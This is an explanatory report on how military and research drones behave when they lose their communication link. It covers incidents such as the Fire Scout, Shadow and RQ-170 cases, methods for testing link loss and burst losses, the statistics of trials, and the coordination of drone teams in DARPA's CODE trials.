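On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, from Patuxent River in Maryland. About 75 minutes after take-off, operators lost contact with it. According to FlightGlobal's *Fire Scout restrictions after lost link*, the helicopter was programmed to return to base but veered north-west. It flew 23 miles into the restricted airspace around the capital. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman who said it was about 40 miles from Washington.

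The operators regained control by moving to a second ground station. The Navy traced the wrong turn to a software anomaly, and The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that the anomaly had combined with a user's action. So the plan was sound, but the aircraft failed to carry it out, apparently only after a particular input.

A test flight exposed the fault, but that was a bad place to find it. Engineers could have looked for it earlier by running the software in a simulator and cutting the link after each action an operator might take. Fire Scouts resumed flying on 10 October. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that the Navy had corrected the software and introduced operating restrictions to prevent a repeat. Presumably the Navy also tested the correction against the original sequence, but FlightGlobal doesn't describe a test.

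On 31 January 2017, Army soldiers at Fort Huachuca in Arizona launched an RQ-7 Shadow, a small unarmed surveillance drone, from a catapult and lost contact with it almost immediately. The Army searched for the drone without success and concluded that it had probably broken up nearby. On 9 February, a hiker found it in a tree near Denver, about 630 miles away.

Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US* reconstructs the route from radar data. The Shadow flew east into New Mexico, then turned sharply north. Radar lost it near the Colorado border after five hours and ten minutes and about 400 miles, an average of 77 miles an hour. At that speed, the remaining 232 miles would have taken three more hours. An Army spokesman said a Shadow can fly for nine hours, so this one probably used most of its endurance.

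The Shadow's software can send it back to its launch point after a lost link. Paul Scharre of CNAS told Stars and Stripes that this programming may have failed and that the aircraft may have held its last heading. A programming failure fits the facts well. Holding the last heading explains the long flight north but not the sharp turn before it, so something on board, or possibly a gust or a damaged control surface, must have changed the aircraft's course. The Army withheld details while it investigated.

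The link failed just after launch, and a test that cuts the link in steady cruise, with a good position fix and every setting loaded, would not cover a failure in the first seconds of flight. A fair test would cut it at intervals from the moment the catapult fires. Neither Stars and Stripes nor The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017) mentions whether the Army had tested the drone this way.

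### The RQ-170 in Iran

In late 2011, Iran obtained an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American stealth surveillance drone. Both governments accept this, but they disagree about why it came down.

Iran announced the capture on 4 December, but its early accounts differed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011), some reports said Iranian forces had shot the drone down, while a military official told the Fars news agency that an electronic warfare unit had taken control of it. An unnamed Iranian engineer then gave a more detailed account in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. In SecurityWeek's summary of that account, the Iranians first jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot, and then fed it false GPS signals to make it land where they wanted, without breaking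 into its control link.

American officials rejected this claim. One called it "ludicrous" in Fox News' *Iran hijacked spy drone with GPS hack?*, and General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force's chief of staff, said the service knew the cause but would not release it, and was certain that Iran was not involved. According to Dawn (2011), a key reason officials gave for suspecting a malfunction was that the drone's program should have returned it to base even without its data link.

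That reason is weaker than it seems. If a return route relies on GPS, an aircraft receiving false signals can follow its program perfectly and still arrive in the wrong place. Under either account, then, we would expect the aircraft not to come home.

The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) points out, though, that the Iranian version conflicts with the RQ-170's lost-link procedure, which did not include landing by itself, even at its real base. The drone was supposed to circle until the link came back or the fuel ran out, so false GPS signals placing it at its base would only have made it circle over Iran. The writer also found it hard to believe that an aircraft landing this way would hit no obstacle and suffer only minor damage. But Owano's *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer* (2011) reports that GPS specialists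 thought the technique was technically possible, although they would not bet on it.

The malfunction account is also incomplete. Iran Times relayed a Fox News report in which a former intelligence official said that a thorough CIA review had failed to reproduce the specific malfunction. This seems to conflict with Schwartz's statement that the cause was known, although the Air Force might have inferred a cause it could not reproduce. Intermittent faults are hard to reproduce, as with the control module from the August 2017 Predator.

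A malfunction seems more likely to explain the loss of the RQ-170, since Iran's version requires two successful electronic attacks and then a landing outside the aircraft's normal procedure, but the public evidence can't settle the question. Whichever explanation is right, the important test is to jam the control link, feed the receiver a false position that drifts slowly, and measure whether the aircraft detects a conflict with its motion sensors. The test would also show what the aircraft does when its navigation system wrongly places it at its destination. No such test of the RQ-170 appears in the public accounts, though the United States would have good reason to keep one secret.

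### What accident rates leave out

*Number of Air Force drone related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (Air Force Times, 2018) cites Air Force Safety Center data showing that Reapers had four Class A mishaps, the most serious category, in a record 292,000 flight hours in fiscal year 2017. That is about 1.4 per 100,000 hours, their lowest rate up to then. The article lists lost links, generator problems and hard landings among the main factors in Predator and Reaper mishaps, but it gives no count for each.

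The Army's Shadow crashed far more often. C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018) reports one accident every 1,839 hours in 2011, when the Army lost 69 Shadows. In 2014 the Shadow had 42 mishaps in 55,537 hours, or one every 1,322 hours. These rates can't be compared with the Reaper's, because a Shadow costs so little that even destroying one would not normally count as a Class A mishap.

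Neither set of figures counts lost links separately. According to the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, the Army sorts aviation mishaps into materiel, environmental and human causes, and materiel failures cause most drone mishaps. A lost link could fall under any of the three, since it could result from a broken radio (materiel), a storm that blocks the signal (environmental) or a missed checklist (human).

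A tester would most like to know how often a contingency plan fails after a link is lost. Accident counts cannot show this because they omit the cases where the plan worked. Suppose the Reaper in the 6 May 2017 accident was the only one whose contingency plan failed that fiscal year. If crews lost a link once every 100 flight hours, the plan failed in one of 2,920 lost links. If they lost a link once every 10,000 hours, it failed in one of 29. Both failure rates fit the same accident record, although they differ by a factor of about 100.

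Lost links probably far outnumber accidents. Investigators of the May 2017 crash noted that interference was common at that airfield, and Scharre described losing a link as not unusual. When a drone circles for ten minutes, reconnects and lands, there is no crash to investigate and seldom a public announcement.

Another bias makes it harder to learn from the failures. Investigators can prove faults on the ground more easily than faults in the air, because much of what they know about a drone comes from data it sent to the ground station. That record stops when the response to the lost link should begin. If the wreckage is also missing, they can examine the crew, the weather and the maintenance records in detail but not the aircraft. Aircraft lost over remote or hostile country are probably the hardest to explain.

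Even the recorded location of a crash can be wrong. If a hiker had not found the Shadow in Colorado, the Army might still list it as having broken up near its launch site, and nobody would have known that its return program needed checking.

An onboard recorder that survives a crash, or a small beacon with its own battery and antenna, would fill some of these gaps. Units could fill the rest more cheaply by logging every lost link, how long it lasted, what the aircraft did and whether that matched the stored plan. Testers could then count the successes, which are missing now, and see which kinds of link loss crews meet most often.

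## How trials inject link loss, delay and intermittency

Accident records leave out cases where a vehicle lost its link without having an accident. A test team can count those cases too, because it breaks the link on purpose. It can also choose when the link fails and repeat the same failure after every change to the vehicle. Each method of breaking the link reproduces only part of a real failure, so what the team learns depends on the method it uses.

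### Ways to break a link

The most flexible method is software that sits between the vehicle's radio and its autonomy and discards or delays messages. *The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017) describes such a system for CODE, a Pentagon research programme on drones that work together under jamming. Testers place an imaginary jammer on the map. When an aircraft comes too close to it, the software intercepts incoming messages before the autonomy can process them, and lets them through again once the aircraft flies clear. The software can also take away satellite navigation by making the aircraft rely on its motion sensors and adding an error to its position. The test director controls these effects with software switches at a workstation, according to *APL Researchers Know the CODE to Unmanned Aircraft Program's Success*, an article from Johns Hopkins APL, which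 developed the system.

The radio keeps working throughout, so this method can't reveal radio faults. It can also give misleading results about how an autopilot detects link loss. Some autopilots use signal reports from their own radio to determine whether the link is lost. If the test software discards the operator's messages but not those reports, the autopilot may treat the link as working.

An attenuator weakens a radio signal by a set amount. Engineers can replace the antennas with cables, put an attenuator in the path, and increase the attenuation until the link fails. In open space, a signal weakens by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so 20 decibels of attenuation simulates a tenfold increase in distance. The setup lets engineers test the real radios just before the link fails, when short heartbeat messages may get through but video doesn't. With a separate path for each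 direction, they can weaken the command link or the return link alone. Because the bench has no antennas, the test doesn't reproduce signal blockage by a banking aircraft's wing, reflections from buildings, or interference from other transmitters.

Switching off a transmitter is simpler and works in flight. Switching off the ground transmitter cuts the command link, and switching off the vehicle's cuts the return link. In both cases the signal stops suddenly and completely. A real link often fades, comes back intermittently or fills with noise, and a vehicle that responds correctly to a sudden, complete loss may still handle those conditions badly.

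Live jamming comes closest to an enemy's attack. Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook*, give a procedure for small drones, written for the US Army. Testers first find the drone's frequencies with a spectrum analyser, an instrument that measures signal strength at each frequency. They then transmit an interfering signal on those frequencies, using a programmable radio and an amplifier of 100 to 200 milliwatts. They do this in three situations:

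1. The drone is on the ground, and the operator tries to take off.
2. The drone is hovering, and the operator tries to turn, move, climb, descend and land.
3. The drone is already turning on the spot, and the testers watch whether it keeps turning after it loses control.

In the third situation, testers check whether the drone keeps following the last command it received. A drone that keeps turning does little harm, but one that keeps flying forward may leave the test area. Testers also record whether the drone changes frequency or lands by itself. Norton and colleagues also list the possibility that the drone cannot reconnect after the jamming stops until someone restarts it. Testers would never find that fault if they simulated link loss with software that discards messages.

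A jamming result applies to one type of signal at one power and one distance, and a more sophisticated jammer may be more effective. The tests can severely degrade nearby Wi-Fi networks, and stronger jammers need a remote range and official permission. Most teams can therefore run only a few jamming tests, which they can use to check results from the cheaper methods.

Trials need to test delay separately from packet loss. *AQUILA* (2025) flew a fixed-wing drone in a climbing spiral to 500 metres, using mobile-phone networks for its link, and measured no packet loss at any height, but the delay varied and sometimes jumped. Discarding packets would not have reproduced this variation. The effect of delay depends on the task. A 300-millisecond delay might not affect an automated mapping flight but can make manual control erratic and dangerous, according to the survey *Dependability of UAV-Based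 Networks and Computing Systems* (2025).

Outdated information can be worse than none. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) simulated four robots that pooled their detections of nearby objects. Discarding 80% of the messages had no effect on accuracy, because each robot detected its own area well enough alone. When the robots used outdated messages, their accuracy score fell from 95.8 to 14.0 out of 100, because they reported objects where there were none.

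### A safety link that doesn't help the vehicle

While the normal link is down, the test team still needs a way to stop a vehicle that misbehaves. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico et al., 2018) describes TACE, a system that engineers tried on small aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base. TACE puts a run-time monitor, or watchdog, that belongs to the testers on board the aircraft. The watchdog has its own radio link to the test team's ground station and takes over the autopilot when the aircraft breaks a preset limit. At Edwards it ran on a separate processor so that a crash of the autonomy software could not disable it. The aircraft's ordinary control link stayed available as a backup.

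The patent *System for testing of autonomy in complex environments* (Scheidt, 2016) adds navigation equipment that works independently of the vehicle's own. The watchdog needs this equipment to get the vehicle's true position when testers feed the vehicle a false one.

This equipment can accidentally help the vehicle. TACE sits between the autonomy and the autopilot and passes the aircraft's position, speed and orientation back to the autonomy (Thuloweit, 2019, *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*). If such a system passed on a good satellite position during a test of lost navigation, the vehicle would navigate using information it would not have in combat. The team should log everything that reaches the autonomy through the test equipment and compare it with what the vehicle's own sensors could have supplied.

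A rescue by the watchdog can also be mistaken for a success, because the aircraft stays inside the range even though its own software failed to turn it back. Testers should count every intervention as a failure of the vehicle. They should also leave enough room between the vehicle's geofence and the watchdog's limit for the vehicle to act first. If the watchdog steps in 700 metres from a boundary and the vehicle's own monitor would turn it at 540 metres, the monitor is never tested.

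In the Edwards trials, the team flew ten scenarios of increasing difficulty, and a lost link was one of the violations that triggered the watchdog. This is a fair test of the watchdog, but if the watchdog responds to the lost link, the vehicle's own contingency plan may never run. In a lost-link trial, the watchdog should ignore the outage the testers created and react only if the aircraft breaks another limit or the safety link fails. Before live jamming, the team also needs to confirm on the ground that the safety link still works with the jammer at full power.

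Testers may not need to rescue a cheap drone over an empty range, and letting it fail would give the clearest result. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon broaden its test safety policies to cover the particular risks of autonomous systems, which would make testing more efficient.

### A test matrix

Suppose a team wants to test six mission phases, four outage lengths, three directions of loss and two navigation states. Testing every combination would take 6 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 144 trials, too many for most flight budgets. A common compromise is to cover every pair of settings at least once, such as landing with a ten-second outage, or a lost return link without GPS. This works well if most faults depend on only one or two settings.

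The phases and outage lengths alone form 24 pairs, and each run can cover only one, so the team needs at least 24 runs. The table shows that 24 are enough. Each cell represents one run and lists the link that fails. GPS works unless marked otherwise.

| Phase | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 2 minutes | Rest of flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Command | Return | Both, no GPS | Command, no GPS |
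| Flight out | Return, no GPS | Both, no GPS | Command | Return |
| Search | Both | Command | Return, no GPS | Both, no GPS |
| Weapon release | Command, no GPS | Return, no GPS | Both | Command |
| Flight home | Return | Both | Command, no GPS | Return, no GPS |
| Landing | Both, no GPS | Command, no GPS | Return | Both |

At least one outage should be shorter than the vehicle's timeout, because the right response is then to carry on.

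The table leaves out 120 combinations, some of them important. For example, it has no run in which both links fail during weapon release and stay down for the rest of the flight, and a team would surely want to add one. Scheidt and colleagues object more fundamentally to statistical test designs for autonomous systems. They argue that the parts of such a system interact in ways that make it hard to treat the settings as independent, and that an enemy who has watched the system may respond with a sequence of actions that no table contains.

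Another gap is the timing of the link loss. A difference of one second hardly matters in level flight, but during a landing it can make a sensible rule dangerous. The Reaper that took off again in August 2023 lost its command link three seconds after touchdown, and a trial with one landing run for each outage length would probably miss that moment.

Extra runs should therefore vary the moment of failure around each transition. For a landing, the team could cut the link at 100 metres, at 10 metres, at touchdown, three seconds later, and once the vehicle has stopped. For a weapon release, they could cut it before the arming message, between arming and firing, while the drone is guiding the weapon, and after impact. Testing all three directions of loss at each of these nine moments takes 27 runs, more than the whole table. A dummy weapon makes the release tests safer, and the team can try the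 first landings at altitude, on an imaginary runway.

### Losses that come in bursts

To reproduce intermittency, testers need a rule that makes the link drop and recover repeatedly, rather than a single outage per flight. Engineers often use the Gilbert-Elliott model, which *Reliability and Error Burst Length Analysis of Wireless Multi-Connectivity* (2019) describes in its simplest form. In this form, the link is either good and delivers every message, or bad and delivers none. At each step, a good link turns bad with probability *p*, and a bad link turns good with probability *r*.

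Take steps of one second, with *p* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.08. The share of time the link is down is

*p* ÷ (*p* + *r*) = 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 20%

On average, an outage lasts 1 ÷ *r* = 12.5 seconds and a good spell lasts 1 ÷ *p* = 50 seconds. Together they take 62.5 seconds, so there are about 58 outages an hour. An outage lasts ten seconds or more if the link fails to recover nine times in a row. The probability of this is 0.92⁹, or 47%, so about 27 outages an hour last that long.

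| | Burst model | Independent losses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time down | 20% | 20% |
| Outages per hour | 58 | 576 |
| Average outage | 12.5 seconds | 1.25 seconds |
| Outages of 10 seconds or more | 27 an hour | One in about 3,400 hours |

A drone with a ten-second timeout would enter its fallback mode about every two minutes under the burst model but might never do so in its working life with independent losses, even though both tests could accurately be labelled "20% loss".

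*From Gaussian Fading to Gilbert-Elliott* (2026) reports that independent losses are nevertheless a common baseline in research on control over unreliable links, and that researchers often either choose the numbers in burst models to suit a scenario or fit them to data. Test tools have encouraged the use of independent losses. For *Adding Forward Erasure Correction to QUIC* (2018), researchers had to modify a popular network emulator (software that imitates a network's faults) because it offered only uniform random loss.

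Even an emulator with a burst model can produce the wrong losses. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) describes one whose "loss rate" setting controlled *p* and whose "loss correlation" setting controlled *r*. Earlier versions of the test passed only the first number to the emulator, which then produced independent losses. Settings of 1% and 35% should have given an average loss of 2.8% in bursts, but one company measured only 0.8% to 1.2%. If the loss-rate setting controls *p*, a tester who wants the 20% link above and enters 20% as the loss rate and 8% for recovery would get a link that is down 71% of the time. The safest check is to record the emulator's output before the trial and count the outages.

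To choose the settings from a measured link, a tester can start with the average loss *L* and the average outage length *B*:

*r* = 1 ÷ *B*, and *p* = *L* × *r* ÷ (1 − *L*)

An hour of recording on the example link would contain about 58 outages, enough to estimate their average length to within about 13%.

The choice of loss model can change how much a design appears to help. Bansal and Gangwani simulated four robots on a 20-by-20 grid that depended on a coordinator's messages to find their waypoints. When 40% of messages were lost independently, robots that were sent each message once reached 55.0% of their waypoints, and robots that were sent two copies reached 86.1%. When the same average share was lost in bursts, they reached 58.3% and 68.3%. The second copy added 31 percentage points with independent losses but only 10 with bursts, because a burst tends to destroy both copies. These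 were simple simulations with 30 runs per condition, but bursts should reduce the benefit of a second copy on real radios too.

A control command that arrives too late may be useless, so *Enabling On-Demand Cyber-Physical Control Applications with UAV Access Points* (2022) counts late messages as failures. It also models a control link through a relay drone as two hops and treats the link as bad when either hop is bad. If each hop were independently bad 20% of the time, the link would be bad 36% of the time.

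The burst model is seriously limited for lost-link tests because it makes the chance of recovery the same every second, whatever the vehicle does. A drone behind a hill stays cut off until it moves, and climbing may restore the link at once. A test of "climb to regain contact" therefore needs link loss to depend on the vehicle's position, as it does with the imaginary jammer in the CODE system.

### What to measure

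Before each run, the testers should write down what the vehicle ought to do. Otherwise they may talk themselves into accepting whatever it did.

| Measure | What testers record |
|---|---|
| Correct branch | Whether the vehicle took the action its rules require for that outage |
| Time to react | Seconds from the last message received to the first change in behaviour |
| Distance outside limits | How far the vehicle went past a boundary, and for how long |
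| Mission result | Tasks completed, compared with the same mission on a working link |
| Recovery | Whether contact returned without a restart, and how long the operator took to regain control |

Timing a vehicle's reaction from the moment testers cut the link gives inconsistent results, because the timeout runs from the last heartbeat received. If heartbeats arrive once a second and the timeout is five seconds, the last heartbeat may have arrived up to a second before the cut, so the measured time will vary between four and five seconds even if the software works perfectly. Timing from the last heartbeat received removes this variation.

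The measures also need to be reported together, because a drone that lands at the first dropout will never cross its geofence or finish a mission. Bansal and Gangwani express the mission result as the percentage of normal performance lost. With a half-second delay, their robots reached 65.8% of waypoints instead of 96.7%, a 32% loss.

### Flights that stopped short of a lost link

Published flights provide useful figures, but they often measure something narrower than a lost-link test does. *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel, 2025) reports tests of small drones at Fort Devens, Massachusetts, in May 2023. Operators flew five models away from the ground station and checked the link every 100 metres. One model kept a usable link to 600 metres and another to 700. The other three still had a usable link at 1,200 metres, the end of the test range.

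Three of the drones could then return home automatically. With GPS, they landed within two metres of their starting points. One of them also flew back from 1,200 metres using vision and landed 41 metres from its starting point. This error, about 3% of the distance, is small enough for landing in an open field but too large for a courtyard.

In all of these tests, the operator commanded the return. The results therefore show how well the drones find their way home, but not whether they would have detected a lost link and started back by themselves. Switching off the ground transmitter at the far marker would have tested both the response to link loss and the flight home.

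*Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (Sahu and Kumar, September 2026) has a similar gap. Sahu and Kumar built a team of three vehicles: a supervising ground rover, a 14 kg carrier drone, and a 1.8 kg drone that takes off from the carrier and lands back on it in mid-air. To land, the small drone needs the carrier's position, which it receives by radio. If messages stop, it estimates that position as if the carrier were still moving at its last known velocity. If the data becomes too old, it should abandon the landing and move away to wait.

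The error in that assumption can grow with the square of the data's age. If the carrier accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, its estimated position is off by at most 5 millimetres when the data is a tenth of a second old, and by up to 50 centimetres when the data is a second old. The small drone has to stay within 40 centimetres of the carrier's centre to dock.

Sahu and Kumar tested the rule for stale data in simulation, where each message had an independent 3% chance of being lost. At that rate, the chance of losing any particular three messages in a row is about 1 in 37,000, so the test would rarely have produced a long gap. Outdoors, 17 of 20 missions succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate from 64% to 95%. But the radio link stayed up throughout, and in the successful missions the carrier's data was only 71 to 131 milliseconds old, so the flights provide little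 evidence about the rule. Cutting the link for a second or two during the final approach would test it directly.

All three failures happened at a release or a docking. In one, the small drone drifted sideways on release and became tangled in a rope. In another, it broke off its approach just before docking. In the third, the carrier could not hover steadily enough to release it. The evidence doesn't tie any of them to the radio link, but their timing is a further reason to give transitions extra runs.

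### What clean results prove

Suppose a team flies 24 comparable runs and the vehicle never crosses a boundary. If the true chance of a breach is *q* per run, the chance of 24 clean runs is (1 − *q*)²⁴. This falls to 5% when

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

After 24 runs without a breach, the team can be 95% confident only that the breach rate is below about 12%. A vehicle that crosses its boundary in one run out of 30 would have a 44% chance of completing all 24 without a breach. A single breach in the 24 runs would raise the limit to about 18%. The team would need 299 clean runs to lower the limit to 1%, and nearly 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

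The 12% figure assumes comparable runs, but the 24 runs in the matrix all differ, so it applies only to that particular mixture of conditions, in which landings are as common as searches. For landings alone, the team has four clean runs, which are compatible with a breach rate of up to 53%. The matrix is good at finding faults that appear whenever two settings are combined, but it is a poor way to estimate how often a rare fault occurs.

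### Combining simulation with flight

A team could easily add 3,000 simulated runs to its 24 flights. If all 3,000 are clean, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% for faults that the simulator can reproduce. For a fault it can't reproduce, such as a radio that won't reconnect after jamming, the team still has only its 24 flights and a limit of 12%. Combining the two sets to claim 3,024 clean runs would be wrong.

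The team can do better by measuring distances instead of counting passes. Before each flight, engineers use the simulator to predict how close the vehicle will come to its boundary, then compare the prediction with the actual distance. Suppose that over 24 flights the differences average zero, with a standard deviation of 15 metres. If the differences follow a bell curve, the engineers can be 95% confident that at least 99% of flights will come no more than 48 metres closer to the boundary than predicted (15 metres times 3.2, a factor from a standard statistical table). They can then simulate all 144 combinations in many different winds. If every simulated run leaves at least 50 metres to spare, the estimated breach rate is below about 1%, compared with 12% from counting passes over the same number of flights.

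This assumes that large errors are as rare as the bell curve implies and that the simulator is equally accurate in combinations nobody has flown. Twenty-four flights can't fully check either assumption. The analysis also covers only small errors by a vehicle that takes the correct branch. A Reaper following the wrong stored plan misses its destination by many kilometres, which a bell curve fitted to good flights would not predict.

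To find wrong branches in a vehicle's decision rules, testers need to simulate outages using the vehicle's actual software. In the CODE system, virtual aircraft run the same autonomy software as the real ones and can join them in a live, virtual and constructive test, which combines real vehicles, people in simulators and computer-generated forces. A team can then test the software in a much larger battle while flying only a few real aircraft.

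The main objection to simulated links is that they are more regular than real ones. At Fort Devens, one drone's connection deteriorated at 800 and 900 metres but was good again at 1,000, probably because of the hills. A simulation using a simple distance formula would have shown it getting steadily worse. *AQUILA* reports irregular delays in flight, but one of its emulated conditions used a constant delay of 120 milliseconds. A constant delay makes experiments easy to repeat but leaves out the irregularity that caused the trouble. Simulated vehicles can also be steadier than real ones. Sahu and Kumar's carrier drone wandered by 0.18 metres in simulation and 0.25 metres outdoors, nearly 40% more, even in light wind.

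The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, says testers must couple digital models with live data to validate and update the models. To simulate link loss, a team can record outages during real flights and replay them in the simulator. Recordings preserve the irregularity that a formula smooths out, but each one applies only to the route the vehicle flew that day. If the simulated vehicle turns for home after the first outage, the rest of the recording no longer matches its position. The team then has to calculate the signal from terrain and distance, and check that calculation with some of its flights along the return route.

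## Trials of drone teams cut off from their commander

If a team of drones loses contact with its commander but its members can still communicate with each other, they can keep cooperating without orders. If they also lose contact with each other, each drone has to estimate what the others are doing. Those estimates can conflict even when every drone follows its rules correctly, so teams need tests beyond those used for a single drone.

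### What the team has to do for itself

A commander in contact with a drone team can compare several video feeds, decide which drone goes where, and send a replacement when one is shot down. If the team loses contact, the drones have to exchange radio messages to combine their observations, divide the tasks and detect losses.

Radio capacity limits what drones can add to their shared picture. Suppose six drones share a channel that carries 200 kilobits a second. A single video stream at 2 megabits a second would need ten times that. A report giving an object's type, position, speed and time fits in about 50 bytes, so the six drones can each send ten reports a second and together use only 12% of the channel.

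The drawback is that the other drones can't check a report against the image it came from. If two drones report trucks 80 metres apart, the team has to decide whether there is one truck or two. Losing GPS makes this harder because the drones' position estimates may drift in opposite directions. The team may then list one truck as two targets, and no method of dividing the tasks can correct that error afterwards.

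A drone detects a missing teammate, like a lost link, when signals stop arriving. It can't determine from this alone whether the teammate has crashed or flown behind a hill.

### An auction without an auctioneer

Many teams divide tasks by auction. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, describe a simple version, the consensus-based auction algorithm. Each drone keeps its own table of who has won each target and with what bid. If the bid is the distance to the target and the shortest distance wins, the steps are:

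1. Each drone works out its distance to every target.
2. It claims the nearest target for which its distance beats the best bid in its table.
3. It broadcasts the entries it has changed, and passes on changes it has heard from others.
4. When it hears a better bid, it replaces the entry in its table. A fixed rule settles ties.
5. If another drone now holds its target, it gives up the claim and bids again.

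Suppose drones A, B and C are at kilometres 0, 4 and 10 of a straight road, and the targets are at kilometres 3, 6 and 12.

| Distance in km | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Drone B | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Drone C | 7 | 4 | 2 |

A and B both claim target 1, and C claims target 3. When the drones exchange messages, A learns that B is closer to target 1, so A gives it up and takes target 2, the only one left. The drones now agree, but their plan isn't the best one. A flies 6 km, which takes two minutes at 50 metres a second. If A had gone to target 1 and B to target 2, the team would have finished in one minute.

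In more advanced versions, each drone claims an ordered list of targets, called a bundle. The drones build their bundles without communicating, so the bundles often overlap, and the drones then exchange messages to resolve the conflicts, as *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026) explains. Each bid reflects how much distance a target adds to the route. In the version that Lott and Honary tested, a drone that loses one target must also release every target after it, because it based its bids for them on a route it no longer follows. Losing one auction can therefore reopen several others, each of which needs more messages.

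### When the team splits in two

Suppose drones A, B and C have agreed on their targets when a ridge cuts C off from the other two. A and B have to decide what to do about target 3, which C had claimed.

| What A and B do | If C is still flying | If C has crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Take over target 3 | Two visits to target 3 | One visit |
| Leave target 3 to C | One visit | No visit |

Neither rule is right in both columns, and A and B can't tell which column applies. C has the same problem with targets 1 and 2. If all three drones are intact and each side also visits the other's targets, the team makes six visits to three targets.

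A target can also go uncovered even if no drone crashes. If C drops target 3 for something more urgent, its message never reaches A and B, whose tables still list C as the winner. If both sides spot a new vehicle, each holds its own auction and sends its own drone. The duplicate visit wastes fuel if the drones carry only cameras, but an armed second drone may attack a place that has changed since the first attack.

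Letting claims expire helps in part. C needs 40 seconds to reach target 3, so A and B could wait two minutes and then send B, which by then is 9 km away at target 1. B would arrive about five minutes after contact was lost, which is late but better than leaving the target uncovered. If C was intact all along, B's trip is still a duplicate. Planners can prevent more duplicates by giving each drone a fixed area to fall back on, or by setting a time and place for the drones to meet and exchange reports. With fixed areas, however, nobody covers the area of a drone that has crashed.

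Lott and Honary simulated teams of four robots visiting ten targets on a grid, and compared six methods of dividing the work. In one experiment, the robots stood still and tried to agree on a complete plan. With perfect communication, the bundle auction reached a plan and kept to it in 98 of 100 cases. When half the messages were lost, it reached a complete plan in 35 cases but kept to it in only nine. Computing time can also be a problem, as the bundle auction typically used 310 seconds of laptop time with 50 targets and perfect communication.

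Two other methods succeeded in all 100 cases at the same loss rate. In one of them, each robot computes the whole team's assignment for itself, and the robots reach the same answer because they start with identical information. They sent no allocation messages in this experiment, so message loss could not affect the assignment. When the robots moved and their information diverged, the same method produced an average of 1.7 duplicate visits per mission under degraded communication.

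The moving robots performed fairly well despite lost messages. With the method that finished soonest, losing 40% of messages lengthened the longest route by only 11%. But each simulated mission continued until the robots had visited every target, so the experiment could measure wasted travel but not permanently missed targets. The simulation also exempted messages that prevented collisions from loss, which real jamming would not do. No condition split the team into two groups for a set time.

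Designers disagree about whether drones that often lose contact with each other should try to reach consensus. *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range* (2018) argues that consensus methods are poorly suited to such drones and uses simpler auctions instead. Reaching consensus takes time, and the network may have changed before the drones finish. Planning less far ahead may help. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026), Lott and Honary compare six bundle lengths with perfect communication and with 25% of messages lost. For the three methods that use bundles, they chose a length of two targets per robot when the aim was to finish early.

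### DARPA's CODE flights

The best-known attempt to fly such a team is CODE, the DARPA programme that used simulated jammers to break links. DARPA's *CODE* describes the aim of having one person supervise a team of existing drones, which would recommend actions for that person to approve or reject. The software had to cope with narrow bandwidth, broken links and the loss of team members.

In early flights at China Lake, California, teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon used the CODE software to control the course, height, speed and sensors of RQ-23 Tigersharks, which are small propeller drones. According to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), the flights exceeded their objectives for getting the infrastructure working. DARPA then chose Raytheon to finish the software.

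The main trials took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests there in 2018, with up to six live and 24 virtual aircraft standing in for strike drones. A commander gave the aircraft objectives and supervised them at first. Then the testers denied them communications and GPS "for extended periods". The aircraft had to search for and engage planned and unexpected targets protected by a simulated air-defence system.

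The commander could not approve anything during those periods. DARPA explains that the aircraft "retained mission plan intent", meaning they kept working towards the objectives they had received earlier. Engaging an unexpected target on that basis goes well beyond flying a stored route and departs from the programme's stated model, in which a person approves the team's actions.

In February 2019, six live Tigersharks flew with up to 14 virtual aircraft in four demonstration runs. DARPA (2019) says the aircraft carried out their objectives even with communications offline and GPS unavailable. Earlier drones that lost their operator went back to their last programmed mission, but a CODE team could share information and adapt to new threats.

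Both accounts describe what the aircraft did but give no measure of how well they did it. DARPA gives the numbers of aircraft, weeks and runs, but not how many targets the team found, missed or visited twice, how long any outage lasted, or whether the drones could still communicate with one another. Even if all four runs in 2019 went perfectly, they are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely.

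The Tigersharks' low speed also made the task easier. DARPA says they had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft meant to carry the software, and the testers scaled the simulated threats to match. But radio delays and computing times don't scale with speed, so an aircraft ten times faster would travel ten times as far on old information during an outage of the same length.

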